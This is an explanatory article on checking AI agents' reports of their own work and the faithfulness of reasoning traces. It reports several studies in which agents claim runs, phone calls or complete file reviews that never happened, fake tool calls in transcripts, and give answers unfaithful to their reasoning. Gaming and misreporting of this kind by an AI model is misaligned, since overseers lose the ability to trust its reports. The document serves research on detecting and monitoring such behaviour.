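English judges faced a related question in autumn 2026, when a boy challenged the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to keep prosecuting him over an offense he allegedly committed at age 11. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the written record of that decision cited a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The citation had the usual form, with a year, a court and a number. *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a chief prosecutor confirmed the decision within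 a week, and that the error emerged only after the boy's lawyers received the record almost six months later. The *Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search.

The prosecutor who wrote the record said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had attributed to *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either, so the dispute moved from whether the case existed to whether it supported the claim. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome, because the question was whether the principles were correct in law, whichever case she had cited for them. The judges rejected the lawyers' criticisms of those principles.

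## Agents' reports and logs of their own work

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model claimed to have run code on a laptop and described the laptop's hardware, but it had no laptop. Transluce found 71 transcripts with claims of this kind. A human programmer could have given the same details truthfully, so the style of the claims did not show that they were false. Anyone who knew which tools the model had could reject them immediately.

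After o3's release, a user looking for oatmeal got a similar answer. The model claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to check how a café operated. The details about the café were plausible, but nobody could have made the calls in that time.

An overseer can look up a citation in a public database, but no such database covers what an agent did on a particular computer. The overseer has to compare the agent's report with the records and files the work left behind.

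### Report, transcript and state

An agent's work leaves three layers of evidence: the work report, the execution transcript and the *state*, which consists of the files, databases and running programs as they are when the agent stops. In the example of the test report, different details call for different layers:

| Detail in the report | What the transcript can show | What the state can show |
|---|---|---|
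| The suite passes | That it passed in the last recorded run | Whether it passes now, if the developer runs it again |
| 214 tests | The count that the testing tool printed | How many tests the project contains |
| 38.6 seconds | The time that the testing tool printed | Nothing |
| Three skipped tests | Which tests the tool skipped, if it listed them | Which tests the code marks for skipping |
| One early failure | The output of the failed run | Usually nothing, once a later run has passed |
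| A stale cache | A command that cleared the cache between the two runs | Nothing, once the agent has cleared it |

The main claim is that the current code passes the test suite. If the agent edited a file after the last recorded run, the transcript covers an older version and the developer needs to run the tests again.

A log can also differ from the actual state of the workspace. In one *AgentSWE* task, coding agents had to add crash recovery to OpenHands, an existing coding agent. During a test, one of the modified versions of OpenHands reported that it had applied a change to its workspace exactly once. The test environment recorded no such change, and an expected file was missing. An entry marked as complete in an agent's log shows that the agent considered the step finished, but the overseer has to check the files to see whether anything changed.

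An agent's transcript is more trustworthy than its report only if the agent can't alter the transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a scoring program to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, which is a reason to keep signed or tamper-evident logs.

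### An answer written before the tool runs

An agent's scaffolding sometimes handles text in a way that leads the agent to report a result without running anything. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping.

A language model does not automatically stop after writing a command so that the scaffolding can run it. If a user asks about the weather in Mumbai, the model may write a call to the weather tool and then, unless something stops it, write the answer that usually follows such a call, including a temperature. Gurram's scaffolding did not stop the model after a command, and it checked for a final answer before it checked for commands. When the model's output contained both, the scaffolding accepted the answer and ended the task without running the tool.

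In one experiment, the commercial models finished 469 runs without executing any tool calls. In 462 of these, the model wrote a command and a final answer together. Some of the answers were refusals or empty placeholders, but a language-model judge found that 272 of the 469 presented an invented action or result. A reader who sees only the model's text might take the command as proof that the tool ran, but the text lacks the tool's result, which only the scaffolding could have added.

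The share of runs with a fabricated result ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These figures come from a strict rule that misses about a third of the cases the judge identified. They also describe older models in one setup. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this scaffolding but in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. This cause of fabrication should therefore be fairly easy to fix by making the model stop after each command.

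People who see only an agent's answer may not notice when the agent has made up a tool's result. Three annotators judged 100 answers against short task descriptions, and Gurram compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that recomputed what the tools should have returned. The verdicts differed on 18 answers. In eight of these, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and the annotators accepted it.

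A simple automatic check is to reject any answer with a number that appears in no tool output. Gurram tried this as part of a monitor for GPT-4o-mini. By the test's rough scoring, only 24% of the 62 answers it stopped were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. One reason is that the check treated the numbers in lists and parts of dates as results.

A number can also match the transcript and still be wrong. In another experiment, Gurram changed one detail of each agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. An answer that repeated the temperature from such a call would match the tool's output but be for the wrong city. To catch this, a checker has to compare the whole call with the user's request.

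### Reviews that skipped files

Newer agents also claim work they haven't done when their tools work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks were a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payment service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. Each collection had at least 100 files but fit in every commercial model's context window, so agents using those models could have read every file.

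The researchers tested 12 models, eight of them commercial products running in their developers' own coding software. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. The instructions asked the agents to explain how they chose what to review.

For each run, a program searched the tool outputs in the transcript for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines appeared. A language-model judge then read the agent's report and the list of opened and unopened files, and decided whether the agent had disclosed that it left files unopened, omitted this or falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

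| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, either by omission or by a false claim. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, only 366 of 775 claims of a complete review (47%) would have been true. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6's misleading reports usually didn't mention the unopened files, while Claude Opus 5's always claimed a complete review.

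The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had read even one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, most likely because they had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete.

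The researchers then ran 1,200 more reviews with six of the models. In half of them, the main agent had to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents, which reported back to it. In the other half, it had to work alone. Subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, so agents were no more likely to admit a gap when they left one. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews because more reviews were complete.

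An agent can also open a file and then describe what it expected to find there. The researchers gave a model one file containing a flawed proof and asked it to approve or reject the proof. In reports approving the proof, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line, although the flawed step was the only one with no justification. The researchers suggest that the model recalled a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, though they haven't established this. The details in these reports were specific and mathematically sound, and the transcript would show that the agent had opened the file, so the problem could be found only by comparing the reports with the proof itself.

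OverclaimBench can't show how often agents mislead users in ordinary work. It has only five tasks, and the researchers made the collections large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### What real reports get wrong

Yang and colleagues sampled work reports from conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. Of the sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. Of those 162, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

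To find out what kinds of claims these are, they examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had conceded after a user objected, and sorted them into four categories. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a default limit on search results and told the user to search again to see them all, but the search page overrode the default. |
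| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a program's silence without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was part of a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed. |

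These shares describe errors that a user noticed and an agent acknowledged. Errors that are harder to notice, such as a wrong explanation for a problem that went away, may be more common than the table suggests.

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and cited real results. One agent uploaded a fix and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but it was the old version that had passed the health check, and the new one had not started. A similar error appears in *AgentSWE*, where GPT-5.5 spent several rounds improving a program that operates a computer. Its final report listed specific features, including a safer way of writing files. The model had written these features in the fourth round, but it delivered the version from the third, in which the relevant file was unchanged from the original.

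Neither report would look suspicious to an overseer who judged it by its detail, because the agent had taken the details from actual work. The reports were wrong because those details described a different version from the one running or delivered. A useful report therefore names the version the agent tested, so that the overseer can check whether the two match.

Developers sent a median of three messages to sort out each problem after they noticed it, while the agent worked for a median of 5.6 minutes. One case in ten took more than half an hour of agent time. These figures leave out the time developers spent reading and testing.

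### Checking each claim against the transcript

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that checks work reports automatically. It uses a language model to read the complete report and only the part of the transcript that came before it. The program picks out claims that the records could confirm or contradict, then uses the four categories to guide its search for evidence. For a claim of success, for example, it checks whether the work covered everything described in the report, and for a cited result, whether the result belongs to the right file and version. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

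The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had labeled. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Faithful claims flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 39 | 14 |

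FaithDetector was about 39 times as likely to flag an unfaithful claim as a faithful one. About a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so most of its flags were correct, unlike those of the citation checkers. Of the claims it didn't flag, 3.3% were unfaithful. False alarms can still add up over a whole report. If errors were independent, a report with five faithful claims, about the average number, would have roughly an 11% chance of at least one.

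In one case, FaithDetector caught a false claim that the simple request missed. An agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a button for loading more. In another case, FaithDetector flagged a claim that the researchers accepted. An agent reported that installing some software packages had created a file that records their versions. FaithDetector flagged this because the agent had not looked for the file afterward. The researchers accepted it because the file had not existed before, the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates that file. How much an agent may infer without checking is partly a matter of judgment, so the detector's measured accuracy depends on the researchers' rules.

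The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. A more basic limit is that a transcript contains only what the agent did and saw. For the plugin that hung, a detector could flag that the agent had tested it only with a mock client, but only running the plugin in normal use could show whether it would start.

### When an agent admits failure

An *admission against interest* is a statement that makes its author's own work look worse. It might be better evidence of authenticity than rich detail, because an agent that is trying to appear successful has no reason to invent one. Mentioning the stale cache in the test report doesn't count, because the agent had already solved that problem and loses nothing by doing so. Mentioning the three skipped tests comes closer, because they limit what the passing result can prove.

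*AgentSWE* compared 61 final reports by coding agents with the agents' commands, files and earlier feedback. In 40 reports, the agent claimed to have completed the task, and the records contradicted nine of these (22.5%). In the other 21, the agent reported failure or partial success, and the records contradicted none. In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 said that its research program was complete and validated and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, a judge had given the program 5 points out of 100 on each of its two trial cases and found no matching citations.

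If admissions made no difference, the chance that all nine contradictions would fall among the 40 claims of completion would be about 1.6%. But the 21 reports that admit failure are too few to show that admissions are always reliable, since the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. These reports also make fewer claims of success for the records to contradict. Most of the programs in the study did badly on new cases, so a report that the records don't contradict may still describe poor work.

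Admissions are also too rare for their absence to mean much. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted the gap in only 19.6% of incomplete reviews. An overseer who knew the overall figures would put the chance that the agent had opened every file at 32% before reading its report, and at only 37% after learning that the report admitted no gap.

It is also unclear whether admissions would remain reliable if training rewarded them. OpenAI concluded that o3 had made false claims about its actions because its training rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, released after this change, admitted that their work was incomplete in 14 of 219 incomplete reviews (6.4%), compared with about 25%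 for the other models.

This comparison doesn't show that the training had no effect, because the test included no version of the models without it. The tasks also differed. A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have finished. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that addresses such cases more directly, by training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts.

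Rewarding admissions can also make them less informative. Suppose 20% of agents with unfinished work admit it, and 1% of agents with finished work add an unnecessary admission. Agents with unfinished work are then 20 times as likely to make an admission. If a judge gives extra credit for any admission, without checking it, and the shares rise to 90% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and an admission becomes very weak evidence of unfinished work.

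If a judge punishes false claims but doesn't reward true ones, an agent can avoid punishment by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues propose testing judges with an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same work. A good judge should give all three the same credit for the work but score the accurate report highest for honesty. For the seven tooltips, the accurate report would list the six the agent added and identify the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error but hide six finished tooltips.

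A judge can make this distinction only by comparing the reports with the transcript or the files. If it does, agents gain nothing from unnecessary admissions, and the developer can use an accurate admission to decide where to look first. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest a report stating that the test with a mock client finished in 19 milliseconds and that nobody had yet checked whether the plugin would start in OpenCode. The original report included the same duration, but with this version the user would have known that the first real start might fail.

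## Reasoning traces

An execution transcript can show that an agent opened a file, but not how a model arrived at an answer. The model does that through its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A reasoning trace is genuine, or *faithful* in researchers' usual term, if its written steps helped produce the answer or at least reflect what did. Nobody can check a trace's faithfulness against a database or a witness, because the process it appears to describe took place inside the model. Developers can save the activations, but these are vast quantities of unlabeled numbers, so researchers have to decode them or run experiments on the model.

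A model that saw a riddle in training might know the answer, a coffee bean, as soon as it reads the question. It could still write a trace that first tries and rejects a pencil and a candle. Every step could be true and follow from the one before, since it is easy to write a valid argument for an answer one already has. The trace would be a good argument for the answer but a false account of how the model found it. This may not matter to an overseer who only wants to check the answer, but one who wants to know whether the model used a leaked answer key needs the trace to be faithful.

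Many traces also contain hesitations, such as "Wait, that's not right", which the argument doesn't need. They are the part of a trace most like the stale cache in the test report, and they make the trace look like a record of real thought. But *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) points out that classical rhetoric taught orators to fake self-correction to seem more credible.

### Stopping the trace early

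The simplest test is to cut a trace off partway and make the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer after a fifth of the trace as after all of it, the rest probably didn't determine the answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence of traces by three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The questions covered mathematics, logic and science, and the researchers dropped any that a model could answer correctly without a trace. Typically, a single sentence moved the model to its final answer, which then hardly changed. Gemma reached this point after 13% to 23% of the trace on average, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

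Before the commitment point, the models often settled on a different answer and then abandoned it, so some of the visible reconsideration was real. Afterward, the traces still contained a lot of hedging and rechecking, but it had almost no effect on the answer. In a further test on competition mathematics, Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changed numbers came before the commitment point, and in 95% when they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%, so the later text can still affect the answer. A forced answer may also be one that the model would have later revised.

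In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) let the model continue 50 times from each step, rather than forcing an answer, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step that proposed rechecking the problem setup made no difference. A later step that questioned the coordinates of point A uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

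Overseers may not be able to find the useful steps by looking for specific doubts. The useful step is a little more specific than the useless one, but judges that read the text rarely found the steps that mattered. Only about 2% of the steps in the main test mattered, and the best of four Qwen models, judging without special training, scored about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. The researchers then trained the judges on labeled examples. Among the steps these judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% did in traces that ended in a right one. Traces with wrong answers may have been easier to judge partly because the decisive step was often the last one, where the model simply wrote the answer down.

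A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. The final answer may depend on a subtotal, but if the model would work out the same subtotal every time, writing it down once doesn't change the odds of that answer. Still, other methods also find many steps that contribute little. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored the causal contribution of each step in traces by eleven models and found that steps that affected the answer were mixed with "decorative" steps that barely affected it. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote for a standard set of mathematics problems were decorative.

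### Reading the answer from the activations

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model could already answer with what its text had revealed. It tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

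At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They forced the model to answer, and they applied a *probe*, a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. They also gave the text so far to a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the answer the trace was heading toward or reply that it couldn't tell.

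On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe had over 90% confidence in R1's answer before the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Stopping R1 whenever the probe reached 95% confidence would have cut 68% of the text and kept 97% of its performance.

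On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement over the trace. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model formed it.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

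The monitor had instructions to be cautious, so part of the gap on MMLU arose because it avoided guessing. Those instructions can't explain why the gap almost vanished for R1 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, since they were the same there. GPT-OSS still showed about half its MMLU gap on GPQA-Diamond, so the gap doesn't always close on harder questions.

### Do hesitations track anything?

Boppana and colleagues then had the monitor mark steps in the MMLU traces that showed backtracking, a sudden realization or a reconsideration. They separated traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (215 of 522 for R1, 124 of 514 for GPT-OSS) from the rest. The table gives the number of marked steps per 1,000.

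| Kind of step | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realization | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All three | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

The models wrote more hesitantly when their activations showed that the answer was still undecided. This is the best available evidence that some incidental detail in traces reflects a real process. In one trace about Python, R1 identified at step 38 that the question concerned version 3 of the language, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

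However, the effect is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only about two. The paper's overall rates imply that roughly 15% of R1's hesitations and 10% of GPT-OSS's came from traces in which the probe's confidence never wavered. The comparison group also includes any trace in which the probe's confidence stayed moderate.

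Hesitations within ten steps of a shift showed no stable pattern. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift as otherwise, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the hesitation seemed to come before the shift, and the results changed with window size.

This is consistent with Scalena and colleagues' finding that hedging continues after the answer has settled. Hesitation can be twice as common while the answer is open and still be frequent afterward, so a single "wait" is weak evidence. A change of course doesn't mean the model has had an insight, either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such changes were rare in the Qwen2.5 and Llama models trained for the study, and usually went with lower accuracy. One would expect the lower accuracy if models mainly change course on questions they find hard.

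### Inserting an error

Another way to test a reasoning trace is to change a step and see whether the answer changes too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error. The third model is a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

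| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks where they were less accurate. The type of task only partly explains this, because Gemma's rate also varied within MMLU, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The contrast was sharpest in arithmetic, where a changed number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school problems and 64.5% on long calculations. The reasoning model resisted errors much better and didn't show the same steady rise as accuracy fell, perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work.

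Some of these figures are too high. Two people labeled a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that it had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the tasks stayed in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller.

Inserting an error into a reasoning trace tests whether the written steps can affect the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. A model that recovers from the error may have noticed it and corrected it without writing the correction down, while one that follows the error may lack the skill to spot it and might have reached its original answer without the trace.

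Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks, a monitor that finds an error in a reasoning trace may raise a false alarm, because the model will get the answer right anyway. On hard tasks the error matters, but the model starts building on it immediately, so the monitor has little time to step in.

### Answers settled before the first step

Researchers can also probe for the answer before the model has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. The score below is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer "no", so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns show how much a trace helped one of the models.

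| Task | Probe's score, five models | Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 99–100% | 87% | 88% |
| Judging social behavior | 99–100% | 90% | 89% |
| Judging sports statements | 81–96% | 78% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 69–88% | 65% | 90% |

Answers were easiest to predict in advance on tasks where the reasoning trace helped least. They were hardest to predict on logical deduction tasks, where models had to write out their reasoning to reach an answer.

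To test whether the probe had found something the models used, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. This changed the answer more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. The reasoning sometimes changed to match. When they pushed one model from a correct "no" to "yes" on a sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The conclusion followed from the false premise, so an overseer who checked only the trace's logic would have accepted it. In other cases, the model kept its true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which a careful reader could catch.

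A model that has an answer before it writes its trace can still change that answer. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, although those were the questions where a trace was least useful. This also limits what error insertion can prove, because a model can follow a bad argument it is given even if it didn't need an argument of its own. The five models were small and not trained to reason at length, and when Cox and colleagues tried the same replacement on a reasoning model, the answer seldom changed.

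A hint in the question sometimes determines a model's answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors option A. When a model chose the hinted option, they tried to predict whether it would have chosen differently without the hint. A probe applied at the end of the trace did this better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole trace. A probe applied before the trace began did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

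In one setting, a probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start of the trace, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer, without mentioning it.

The comparison favors the probes, because Mirtaheri and Belkin left out traces that openly mentioned the hint, and a stronger monitor might have noticed more. But it still shows that the activations can contain information that a reader of the text misses. Du and colleagues found a related effect when they gave 100 moral dilemmas to the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The share of traces with at least one step that changed the likely answer was 58% without a hint and only 15% with one.

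Activations can mislead too. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace. When the overlap was large, removing the shared features was only 8% more likely than usual to have a large effect on the answer. So a trace may engage the same internal concepts as the answer and still have little to do with what produced the answer.

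### Asking the question both ways

The tests so far require control over the model's text or access to its activations, which users of commercial models often lack, but anyone can ask a question and its reverse. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things, such as the release dates of two films. In each pair, the answer to one question is "yes" and the answer to the other is "no".

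Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no". It answered "no" to this second question in 126 of 200 attempts. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but the model can't have been applying one consistent rule. In other pairs of questions, models changed the facts between answers, for example by giving the same film two release dates.

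The researchers collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean toward "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. With a much longer budget, Claude's rate rose slightly because it sometimes invented reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer.

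Different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, so each trace could accurately reflect what the model recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because probes could detect some of the lean toward one answer before the reasoning began. A low rate doesn't prove that a model's traces are faithful, because a model that recalls the right answer to both questions and then makes up a justification for each will pass every time.

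### How far to rely on a trace

Reasoning traces can reveal things the final answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An overseer who read only the answers would have missed these words in most of the cases where they appeared.

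These figures probably overstate how often models acknowledge an influence. Young searched for keywords, and words like "pattern" or "source" can appear in a trace for other reasons. The study also covers only cases where the model followed the hint, so it can't show how much more likely a mention is when the hint affected the answer.

Traces are most informative on hard tasks, because when a model can't solve a problem without writing, part of the computation has to happen in the text. That fits R1's results on GPQA-Diamond, the probes' poor results on logical deduction and Gemma's tendency to follow errors in long calculations. An overseer can often check whether a task requires a trace by having the model answer without one. If the model does just as well, the overseer should treat the trace as an argument to check on its merits, not as a record of how the model decided.

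A trace isn't more trustworthy because it looks careful. Models hedge and recheck even after their answers have stopped changing, and judges reading the text can't reliably pick out the steps that affected the answer. An overseer has good reason to investigate when a trace mentions a leaked answer key, but the absence of any mention is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use the key, even if the trace considers every option twice.

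Any link between hesitation and real uncertainty may not last. It depends on tasks being hard for models, and tasks get easier as models improve. In Boppana and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the final answer was easier to decode early in the largest model's traces than in smaller models' traces. Du and colleagues found that larger models, and models allowed to think at length, did better mainly because the right answer was already likely at the first step. The link also depends on training not rewarding hesitation for its own sake.

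Finally, the reasoning has to be written down. Some experimental models carry out their intermediate steps in activations and write no trace. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one such model settled on an answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases. It usually switched away from a wrong answer that looked plausible, and it was more accurate when it switched, but none of these switches appeared in text an overseer could read.

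## What judges reward and what training teaches

What a model learns about detail from reinforcement learning depends on what its judges like, and many judges read only the finished text.

### How judges respond to detail

People give credit for irrelevant details. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus (1989) had mock jurors read about a trial for robbery and murder. Eyewitnesses who remembered trivial details, such as what a customer was buying, were more persuasive, even when the details had nothing to do with the culprit. Jurors may have reasoned that someone who remembers small things also remembers faces.

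Developers now use language models for much of their judging, and these models have similar preferences. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for biases in these judges. It starts with pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. A second model rewrites the worse answer to give it some trait, such as more elaboration, while trying not to improve its substance. If the judge then picks that answer more often, the program records a bias.

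The program found that one small judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, preferred specific information even when general information suited the question better. The judge also preferred elaborate answers whose extra detail added nothing, and detailed answers over more accurate ones, even if the details were false or unverifiable. A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, chose the wrong answer in 36.7% of the original pairs and in 46.8% after the wrong answers were rewritten to be more elaborate.

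Elaborate answers are also longer, and judges tend to favor length. To separate the two, Lai and colleagues rewrote the worse answers to add a mixture of traits, then cut them back to about their original length. The rewriting raised two judges' error rates by about 21 percentage points on average, but only about 2 points of that increase remained after the cut. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the key to the effect, but cutting an answer removes detail as well as length, so the test can't show how much of the 21 points came from each. The program also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B favored concise answers and simple explanations, so its preference for detail was not uniform.

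Models also rely on detail when asked directly whether a text is truthful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and people's descriptions of acquaintances. When the models mentioned specific detail in their reasons, their verdicts were right 58% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the material.

The researchers examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama 3.1 had mentioned specificity. It called 67 of them fake because they lacked detail, but 13 of these were genuine. It called the other 19 genuine because they were specific, but seven of these were fake. Detail was therefore somewhat useful in this collection. But people wrote the fake reviews, for a dataset published in 2011, and a language model could have added specifics to all of them.

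Invented sources are especially persuasive. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, the correct answer was stated plainly, while the wrong one came with fabricated citations, named institutions and scholarly jargon. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

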